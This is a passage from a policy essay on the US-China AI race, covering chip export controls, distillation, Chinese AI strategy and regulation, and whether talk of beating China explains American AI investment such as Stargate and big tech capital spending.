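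This doesn't prove that the controls failed. A developer can come close to the frontier by putting most of its chips into one model, but then have too few left to serve many customers. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy chips freely. Those developers also got a good deal of American compute anyway, through the H800 and rented data centers.

Tighter enforcement may have a larger effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Unnamed sources in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. If that is accurate, one leading Chinese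 developer relied heavily on rented American chips to keep up.

The controls may also have changed what kind of AI China builds. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how developers behaved around four American decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidized domestic chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted how often people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, "forked" a project, or made their own copy to work on. They compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and activity they attributed to China with activity they attributed to the United States.

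Around the four events, forks of language model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted access to compute. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also wrote more papers, relative to Americans, on making models smaller and cheaper to run. Jin and colleagues take both results as signs that restrictions make open models more valuable, because a company can run and adapt them without depending on a foreign supplier.

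The way the researchers identified countries is a serious weakness. GitHub's records don't reliably show where a user lives, so they counted every fork in the first 18 hours of the day as Chinese and every fork in the last six as American. If the hours are in Greenwich time, as GitHub's normally are, the Chinese group includes the European and Indian working days and the morning on the American East Coast. It also covers three times as many hours, and a group that starts with more forks will gain more of them from the same percentage growth. The Chinese rise was about twelve times the American one, so the longer period probably can't explain all of it, but some of the rise may well have come from developers in Europe or India.

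Other events could also have caused the rise. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and programmers may have been reacting to that model. Comparing language model projects with other software doesn't remove this problem, since the release would mainly affect language model projects. The result on research papers has a similar flaw because it rests on the gap between Chinese and American paper counts, which would also widen if Chinese researchers published more about AI in general.

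Jin and colleagues claim only an association and note that China was promoting open-source software well before the chip controls. The controls can't have created that policy, but they may have strengthened it, which would be a result American officials hadn't planned for.

### Measures against distillation

A Chinese developer with too few chips can still benefit from American compute by distilling an American model, which takes much less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch.

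Chip controls don't prevent distillation. The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights didn't either, because a distiller needs only the model's answers, and the weights never leave the American company. BIS removed the export classification for weights in November 2026, along with most of that rule.

Much of the defense therefore falls to the developers. They can check customers' identities, look for groups of accounts sending suspiciously systematic questions, and hide the reasoning steps that make a model's answers most useful for training. But stricter identity checks also burden honest customers, and hiding the reasoning makes it harder for them to see why a model gave a wrong answer. Developers can detect fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic did, but sometimes only after millions of exchanges.

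Chow reported that by July 2026, how tightly to control access to frontier models had become one of Washington's main questions about AI. The race narrative creates pressure for supervision at home, because a government that wants to keep an American model's answers from Chinese developers has to care about how the American company screens its users, and perhaps about whether the company should release the model at all.

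### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

The voluntary framework for reviewing models before release comes from Trump's June 2026 executive order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

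The administration's voluntary framework is formally different from a licensing system, which forbids a company to act until the government approves. A developer may decline to join the framework and release its model anyway. But after June 12 every developer knew that the Commerce Department could take a model away after its release. A company that has spent heavily on a model and promised it to customers therefore has a strong reason to get officials' agreement first, much like a company applying for a license.

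It is harder to say how much of this was about China. Export controls restrict foreign access by definition, but officials might have worried about criminals, or about foreign users generally. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026), so outsiders couldn't check how much weight officials gave to Chinese developers.

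The withdrawal is hard to reconcile with the version of the race narrative that Trump uses against regulation, because it kept a leading American developer's best models from customers for 19 days, the kind of delay that he and Sacks say the country must avoid. It is more consistent with the version that treats AI as a strategic weapon, since few governments would let a private company decide alone who gets such a weapon.

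Developers might even have been better off with a licensing law, which would normally set out which tests a model must pass, how long officials may take to decide and how a company can appeal. Critics of regulation could challenge those terms in Congress.

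## How rivalry with the United States shapes Chinese policy

In its competition with the United States, China's government mainly fears depending on technology that Washington can cut off, so it wants to make that technology at home and use AI throughout the economy. AGI plays only a small part in how it sees the competition. This matters for American policy because the argument for racing to AGI depends on another country racing too, or starting soon.

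### What Chinese strategy documents call for

The State Council tied AI to national power in its 2017 plan. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a translation in which the aims include integrating AI with "the economy, society and national defence" and achieving "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation".

The AI+ initiative of 2025 is more practical. It is meant to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, science and public services, and Transformer notes that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which many countries came to share.

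In July 2025, days after Trump's AI Action Plan appeared, China published a plan for global AI governance. *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* (Davutoğlu) says the plan calls for shared rules and a role for the United Nations, but is also a way to win acceptance abroad for China's state-led model. A year later, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. No major Western democracy joined, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

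The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, is the most openly competitive of these documents. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, says that "major-country rivalry is growing more intricate and intense than ever" and warns of "hegemony and power politics", a standard Chinese phrase for American dominance. It promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. He also saw striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan, since both governments present AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development.

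China wanted its own chip industry long before the American chip controls, and in 2014 it set out to become a leader in every major part of the industry by 2030. In 2018, weeks after the United States imposed sanctions on the telecommunications company ZTE, Xi Jinping told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that two waves of American restrictions had made self-sufficiency a priority. This is a fairly clear case of rivalry changing policy, since China put more effort into an existing goal after the restrictions.

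### Whether China is racing to AGI

The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI only once, in part of a sentence that EUCLERA translates as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese original, reproduced in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks without necessarily matching people at them. When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, used the term in 2023, an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* soon explained it in this more modest sense.

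Even so, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, does not mention it. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, takes the difference to mean that officials regard AGI as worth researching but not urgent.

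Several Chinese companies are much more ambitious. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI the company's ultimate goal, and the founder of Zhipu AI, another leading developer, said it aimed "to lead the world". Chinese developers define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several, according to Graylin and colleagues, who think this difference from American ideas may cause misunderstandings. But many American developers define AGI in a similar way.

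Where the Chinese government puts money and chips gives some indication of its aims. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented this evidence in early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a skeptic. The believer's best financial evidence was a five-year Bank of China program worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) and a $47 billion state fund for chips. But the bank program also covered robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and a government might want its own chips for economic or military reasons.

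China's government does not seem to be in a hurry to build AGI. When its industry ministry funded projects under the label of AGI, it planned data centers with 1,024 chips each, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, so American export controls alone don't seem to explain its lack of large clusters. It spread those chips across many small data centers that often stood partly idle. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have brought more of them together. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 also suggest a lack of urgency.

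China's interest in robots and factories is weaker evidence against an AGI race than it looks. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that exposing AI to real-world problems in that city supports China's progress toward general AI. An official who shared these views could fund robots and industrial AI partly as a route to AGI.

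ChinaTalk judged the skeptic's case stronger, but added that a radical centralization of resources, along with a change of tone, could signal a change. There have been some signs of movement since then:

- **Ownership:** DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and its valuation depends partly on an expectation that the state will support it.
- **Compute:** The Five-Year Plan calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters".
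- **Exports:** In October 2026 China introduced new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing safety consultancy, did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

None of these amounts to a national AGI project. A feasibility study is only an early step toward a working cluster, and central and local governments seek shares in many start-ups. Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips in other countries, which would be unusual for a top-priority state project. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank also gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it thought such a loss unlikely in the near term.

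China's government therefore does not appear to be racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, though some Chinese companies would like to reach AGI. This conclusion is less reassuring for Washington because Beijing could decide to race later and, if its chip program succeeds, would already have much of the hardware.

### Several races at once

In April 2026, Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Chan said they and most of China's AI industry are instead competing in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, while trying to make the country self-sufficient in chips.

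| Goal | What Chinese companies are doing | Why China favors it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Building models that use only some of their parameters for each word, and storing numbers less precisely | Chips and capital are scarce |
| Adoption | Releasing open-weight models, which have overtaken American ones in downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face | Free models appeal to developers who care about cost |
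| Physical integration | Making robots, including more than 5,000 humanoids by one company, Unitree, in 2025 | China is strong in manufacturing and electronics |
| Chip self-sufficiency | Supplying 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025 | The United States restricts chips and chipmaking equipment |

These goals overlap with AGI more than the list suggests. A company that learns to train a good model with fewer chips can use the same methods to train a better one with more chips. Chan also concedes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered. China therefore has good reason to compete in other areas for now, and its preferences might change if it had plenty of chips.

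Chan's list includes little about the armed forces, although Chan notes that they have long wanted AI for attack and defense. According to Janes, a defense publisher, the Five-Year Plan prioritizes "intelligentised" warfare, emphasizing AI and autonomous systems. China may therefore be competing hard in military AI even if it isn't racing to AGI.

### Strict rules and state promotion

The Chinese government regulates AI services while spending heavily to promote them. Its 2023 Interim Measures were the country's first regulation specifically for generative AI services, according to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*. Chinese law requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", prevent content that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social stability, and label AI-generated content.

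Enforcement became stricter in 2026. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, punished apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labeling rules. In September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and false statements by AI. The same month, a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework extended its coverage to AI agents and open-source models.

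China both promotes and regulates AI companions. In the Five-Year Plan, officials promise to develop "companionship-oriented" applications to increase consumer spending. The final rules on companions ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. Officials softened several other requirements before finishing the rules, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

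The law professor Angela Zhang, writing in the DigiChina forum, identifies two methods in the plan. With "trigger-based regulation", officials let a technology spread and step in quickly once a concrete problem appears. With "sandbox regulation", they create legal zones for products that existing law would keep off the market. Zhang's example is robotaxis, which operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities had allowed commercial service in only six.

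### Whether regulation has slowed China down

China regulates chatbots more strictly than the United States, where opponents of regulation warn that rules could let China win the AI race. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, points out that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K3 appeared under China's rules. A country can evidently require AI services to be licensed and still stay within months of the frontier.

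The rules may still hold back Chinese AI development. Chinese developers told Graylin that they already found the rules burdensome, and their best models trail American ones. But they also have far fewer chips, which is a more obvious reason for the gap. The size of the gap doesn't show how much of it, if any, comes from regulation.

Most of China's AI rules govern what a service may tell the Chinese public, so developers can keep working on their next model while they wait for approval. Chinese developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes delays at home less costly.

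China's experience therefore helps rebut sweeping claims about regulation more than it helps assess particular American bills. California's SB 1047 addressed catastrophic harm, whereas Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators described "safety" mainly as security and control of information. A Chinese license shows that a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics, but it gives little indication of how long it would take to show that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon.

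The example of robotaxis suggests that regulation can even help a country move faster if companies need new laws before they can operate. The United States may find this hard to copy. Zhang argues that China's hierarchical political system lets it coordinate legislation, permits and local trials more quickly, but that slower democratic systems may better protect liberty and public safety.

### Chinese reactions to American race talk

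Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the 2025 World AI Conference when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. An official who proposes to restrain Chinese developers has to explain why they should slow down while Washington is promising to dominate them.

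This is one person's remark, which Transformer reports secondhand through Sacks. Later events suggest that American race talk may have slowed the advocates of safety rules but didn't stop them. Xi gave the conference's keynote for the first time in July 2026 and made safety one of its main themes. Paul Triolo, who attended, thought the speech showed that China's growing community of safety researchers now deserved to be taken seriously. In September the Concordia AI newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI.

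Chinese officials usually present China as refusing to race. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in 2025 that it would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Loke describes China's policy of openness as an offer to countries that fear an "AI Iron Curtain". Washington's talk of dominance makes that offer more attractive, because a government in Africa or Southeast Asia may prefer a supplier that talks about sharing.

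In private, Chinese participants at the 2026 conference complained most about export controls and American blacklists of Chinese companies. Several argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese developers have more compute, because developers who are short of chips test less thoroughly. This argument suits companies that want to buy chips, and developers might not use the extra compute for safety. Many participants were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would keep an agreement.

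Rivalry is also useful to people in China who want money or contracts. In February 2025 Gao Wen, the head of the state-backed Pengcheng Lab, wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The chairman of the Bank of China called large AI models a pillar of national security when announcing the bank's trillion-yuan program. Both may have believed what they said. American executives have made much the same case when asking for public money.

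Chinese companies can gain more from adapting their products to the policy than from repeating its slogans. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when agencies compare bids, so a Chinese product could cost up to 25 percent more than a foreign one and still win. Some data centers that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because public-sector customers had come to expect it.

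State support has drawbacks for companies that want to sell abroad, because a government shareholder can put off foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues report that these companies often resist when central or local governments ask for a stake. Local officials have more immediate concerns than competing with the United States, because their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability.

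### What censorship hides

In a KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) warns against taking this at face value. Chinese censors have removed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticized a planned national internet ID, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

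People in China can still complain about some effects of AI, such as fraud and lost jobs. But Wang points out that they have no independent unions, digital rights groups or public-interest lawyers to turn complaints into political pressure. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from the muted public debate that the Chinese public supports the government's strategy, or even wants to compete with the United States.

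Censorship also makes executives' statements harder to interpret. Chinese founders saw Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, disappear from public view for years after he criticized financial regulators. Wang thinks they have learned to leave the largest questions about AI to the state. A founder who never mentions AGI may be cautious rather than uninterested. If a founder does discuss it openly, the government evidently permits the subject but may not share the goal.

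A Chinese government that was racing to build AGI might prefer not to say so in official documents. But ministries, banks and local governments use these documents to decide what to fund, so if the leadership wanted AGI above all and wrote about factories and hospitals instead, much of the money would go to the wrong projects. A separate secret program is still possible, but if it needed hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, the buildings and power lines would be hard to hide from satellites.

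## How race talk affects investment

American companies already run computing clusters as large as those China's Five-Year Plan only proposes to study. Most of the money came from private investors and comparatively little from the US government, but politicians' and executives' talk of beating China may still have affected how much the companies spend and how fast they build.

Race talk could raise investment in four ways. A government that wants to beat China can buy AI systems or subsidize chip factories. It can also grant data centers permits faster and help them get electricity, so that they start earning money sooner. Lenders may charge less interest if they think Washington would rescue a company it considers vital to the race. And investors may pay more for shares if they believe that whoever beats China will win an enormous prize.

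Contracts and subsidies leave public records. Investors' beliefs mostly don't, so their effect could be large and still be hard to see.

### Public money and faster permits

The Pentagon's AI budget request a little more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI had recommended a fivefold increase, so the commission may have had some influence but got much less than it wanted.

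Palantir and Scale AI both pushed for a larger budget to counter China. Scale AI got a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, though the government may end up buying less. These contracts are the most direct link between race talk and revenue, although the armed forces would presumably have wanted software for analyzing intelligence even without a race.

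The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion over several years for American chipmaking and research. Congress passed it partly out of fear of China and partly because a chip shortage during the pandemic had shut down car factories. Much of the money supports chips that have little to do with AI.

The federal government has mostly offered data center developers permission rather than money. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump promised emergency declarations that would let AI companies generate electricity at their own sites. That could be very valuable to developers because connecting to the grid can take years. In Northern Virginia, the wait grew from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped taking connection requests, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers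 Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

A company can avoid the wait by building its own gas plant, but this usually costs more. Faster permits therefore probably affect when and where companies build more than whether they build. But if electricity limits them, getting it years earlier also lets them spend more in the meantime.

The effect of possible government protection on lending is harder to trace. OpenAI asked the US government for loans and purchase guarantees in 2025, and lenders who expected such help might accept riskier borrowers. They would then charge interest rates too low for the borrowers' finances, but nobody appears to have measured whether this has happened. Lenders have not acted as if a rescue were certain. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) reported that many data center loans go to separate companies set up to limit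 the damage from a default.

### What the largest companies spend

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) warns that careless comparisons between public research budgets, venture capital and companies' capital spending can make AI investment look more exceptional than it is. Capital spending is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on such assets in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026).

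Their plans for 2026 grew during the year. The figures below come from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, who estimated Microsoft's January figure.

| Company | Plan for 2026 as of January | Plan for 2026 as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
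| Total | About $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon, for example, said only that most of its spending was for its cloud business, AWS, which also sells ordinary storage and computing.

These annual figures also leave out most of what the companies have promised to spend later. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. Those sums cover several years and include energy and inventory. Some of the money will be counted as capital spending when Alphabet takes delivery, so adding the commitments to the annual totals would count it twice.

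Federal funding is small by comparison. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the Pentagon's entire 2024 AI request in less than a day and the CHIPS Act money in a little over three weeks.

Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Chan told the House committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and its planned spending for 2026 is more than three times Alibaba's three-year total. The gap is also wide among AI developers. Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion by early 2026, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

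The Chinese state makes up some of the difference. Besides the Bank of China's trillion-yuan program, it has a new $138 billion national venture capital fund whose main targets include robots and other physical uses of AI. But both sums are spread over several years and several industries.

American AI companies may well be investing more out of worry about one another than about China. They could have stopped raising their budgets long ago and still outspent their Chinese rivals, but Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Spending may be a poor measure of a lead, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier on much smaller budgets. That may be a reason for Washington to want more investment, but it doesn't show that the companies are investing because of China.

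### What companies tell shareholders

One simple test of a company's motives is to compare what it tells Washington with what it tells its shareholders. The contrast is sharpest at Meta, which has warned officials and voters about Chinese competition, both directly and through a group it funds. In October 2026, it gave investors a commercial explanation, saying that its AI system, Muse, was very expensive to run but should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and then profitable once revenue had grown.

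In October 2026, Amazon's managers based their case to shareholders on growth. They said AWS could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and could reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years, which they called a "once in a lifetime opportunity". Alphabet said its spending supported its investments in AI. On a July 2024 call, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that the risk of underinvesting was much greater than the risk of overinvesting.

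| Company | Case to officials or voters | Case to shareholders in October 2026 | Mentions of China in the passages quoted from the October call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Regulation would help Chinese competitors | Lower running costs will make Muse profitable | 0 |
| Amazon | Antitrust bills would endanger national security, through an industry group | Cloud customers want more capacity | 0 |
| Alphabet | Antitrust bills would endanger national security, through an industry group | The spending supports its AI investments | 0 |

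OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, by contrast, mentioned China more than 30 times. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because Fitzgerald quotes only the parts of the calls that deal with spending. The companies may have mentioned China elsewhere, for instance as a market or a source of parts. But if fear of China were a main reason for the spending, executives would have had most cause to mention it in those parts. Fitzgerald also found that neither Amazon nor Alphabet mentioned superintelligence on their calls.

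Executives talk to shareholders about returns and to officials about national strength because that is what each audience wants to hear, so neither set of statements gives a full account of a company's motives. Misleading shareholders carries more legal risk, but an executive can leave out a private worry about China without misleading anyone. Still, the comparison shows that the companies have a commercial case for their spending and think it is the one investors want to hear.

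Investors don't always accept that case. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reported that Amazon's shares fell in October 2026 because its AI spending overshadowed the growth of its cloud business. Shareholders who valued an American victory over China for its own sake would have had less reason to sell. Investors also had reason to worry about free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow was about $62 billion over the 12 months to September, down 70 percent from a year earlier.

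Investors in private AI companies may be more receptive to talk of a race because they have less revenue to judge these companies by. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI attracts venture capital partly because its promises lie too far in the future for anyone to check. In this account, geopolitical rivalry is one of several uncertainties that make the promise seem urgent. Race talk could plausibly affect investment this way, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much money such talk attracts. Promises to cure diseases or automate office work could attract the same investors without any mention of China.

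### Stargate

Stargate is the best-known investment project that politicians have linked to the race. On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced it at the White House with Sam Altman, Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately.

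The written announcement promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and protect national security, but it did not name China. Trump, however, called China a competitor and said that the investments he was announcing were "money that normally would have gone to China or other countries". Ellison, Son and Altman did not mention China in presenting the project. Ellison spoke about health records and cancer vaccines, Son about superintelligence, and Altman about jobs and building AGI in America. Defense One nevertheless headlined its article *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025).

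Trump's claim that the money would have gone to China is hard to believe in Stargate's case. Export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips there, and OpenAI had little reason to build its main data centers in a country whose companies it was trying to beat.

Son credited the decision to Trump's election rather than to China, telling him, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won," but he had good reason to flatter the president. He also recalled that when he had offered to invest $100 billion a month earlier, Trump told him to go for $200 billion. The final $500 billion may partly reflect what Trump wanted to hear.

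The first data centers were under construction before Trump took office, as Ellison said at the same event. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing in Abilene, Texas, to May 2024. OpenAI had also already wanted to build a $100 billion data center complex with Microsoft, but the talks collapsed in 2024 as Microsoft grew wary of spending so much on a rival. BeBeez describes Trump's election, and his promise to cut red tape, as an opportunity to revive the project. The new administration may therefore have made the plan larger or faster, but OpenAI wanted enormous data centers before the election.

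### Who pays for it

Stargate is a privately funded joint venture, as GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* points out. Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, with SoftBank responsible for the finances. But most of the early money for the Abilene site came from elsewhere. According to Siegler, the Stargate company had not invested in the site when JPMorgan had already agreed to lend $9.6 billion for it. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash.

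Crusoe and Blue Owl own the site and lease it to Oracle. Oracle owns the chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI, which has to pay with customer revenue or new investors' money. By November 2025, Oracle had sold $18 billion in bonds to pay for its commitments to OpenAI, and analysts at KeyBanc expected it to need $100 billion in loans over four years.

The lenders are therefore betting largely on OpenAI's growth. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had made commitments worth $1.4 trillion while expecting $20 billion in revenue for 2025. OpenAI doesn't have to pay the $1.4 trillion in a single year, so the comparison exaggerates the immediate problem. But HSBC calculated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion in funding even if it were making more than $200 billion by 2030.

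These accounts of the financing mention no federal loans or grants. If the US government's fear of China sustains this financing, it does so indirectly, by making lenders more confident.

### What the companies have built

Epoch AI estimates that by November 2026 all eight buildings at Abilene were running, with chips equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100s, at a cost of $31.2 billion. That is about 6 percent of the $500 billion promised over four years, and nearly two of those years had passed. The companies have spent more in total because they are also building elsewhere.

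Two other Texas sites had no computing power online in July 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects a cost of $53 billion for one, and its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects $32.5 billion for the other. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites under active development, with more than 9 gigawatts of capacity planned in total by 2029, comparable to New York City's peak electricity demand. Four months later, OpenAI leased an additional campus of 10 gigawatts from a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). OpenAI has also backed out of some plans, including an expansion at Abilene, where Microsoft took over the adjacent site.

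It will be hard to tell whether the partners have kept their $500 billion promise, because OpenAI has changed what counts as Stargate. Seetharaman and Wang reported for Reuters that the name now covers almost everything OpenAI does with chips and data centers, including projects that began months before the announcement. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* noted that some "Stargate" sites don't involve SoftBank.

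According to Cleanview, Amazon's data center for Anthropic in Indiana passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, before Stargate's Abilene site did. The Indiana data center isn't part of Stargate, but Amazon had ample reason to build it because Anthropic needed computing power and Amazon sells it.

### How much they would spend anyway

Most of the private spending would probably have happened without the race narrative. Companies had customers to serve and rivals to keep up with, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI in the October 2026 results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Race talk is more likely to have affected defense contracts, and perhaps the speed and location of some data centers.

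Direct federal support can explain only a small share of the investment boom. Even if all of the Pentagon's $1.8 billion request and all of the CHIPS Act money, spread over five years, were due to fear of China, the total would be about $12 billion a year, less than 2 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. Subsidies can also attract private money, but they would have to attract an implausible amount to explain the whole boom.

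No clean estimate of the race narrative's total effect on investment appears to exist, and the effect of investors' beliefs is especially hard to limit to a range. Every large American developer has been hearing about a race with China for years, so there is no similar group of companies to compare them with. The talk also grew louder as models improved and customers bought more, so any of these could explain a rise in spending after a politician's speech. Internal board papers might show whether directors approved a data center because of China, but companies rarely publish them.

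The internet boom suggests that a surge in investment like this doesn't need a foreign rival. Capital spending by listed American telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Marciniak attributes the rise to deregulation, better fiber optics, easy money and overly hopeful forecasts of internet traffic. The AI boom has been faster, with the four companies' spending on course to nearly triple between 2024 and 2026, but those companies also started with much larger profits than the telecommunications companies had.

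## Innovation as an explanation of frontier scaling

The innovation explanation for scaling is that companies spend on AI computing because a developer that uses more compute generally gets a better model, and better models find new uses. This explanation is simpler than one based on talk of China, which can explain only a small part of the spending.

### How fast compute has grown

Developers have increased the compute they use to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) with company estimates from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

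| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for training frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 1.5× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Spending rises 3.5-fold and compute per dollar rises 1.5-fold, which together increase compute about fivefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

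Some of that money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Chip supply also limits scaling. Frontier developers have increased their compute faster than the chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that others still use most of it. Once the leading companies use most of it, their compute can't grow much faster than chip production.

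### What a scaling law predicts

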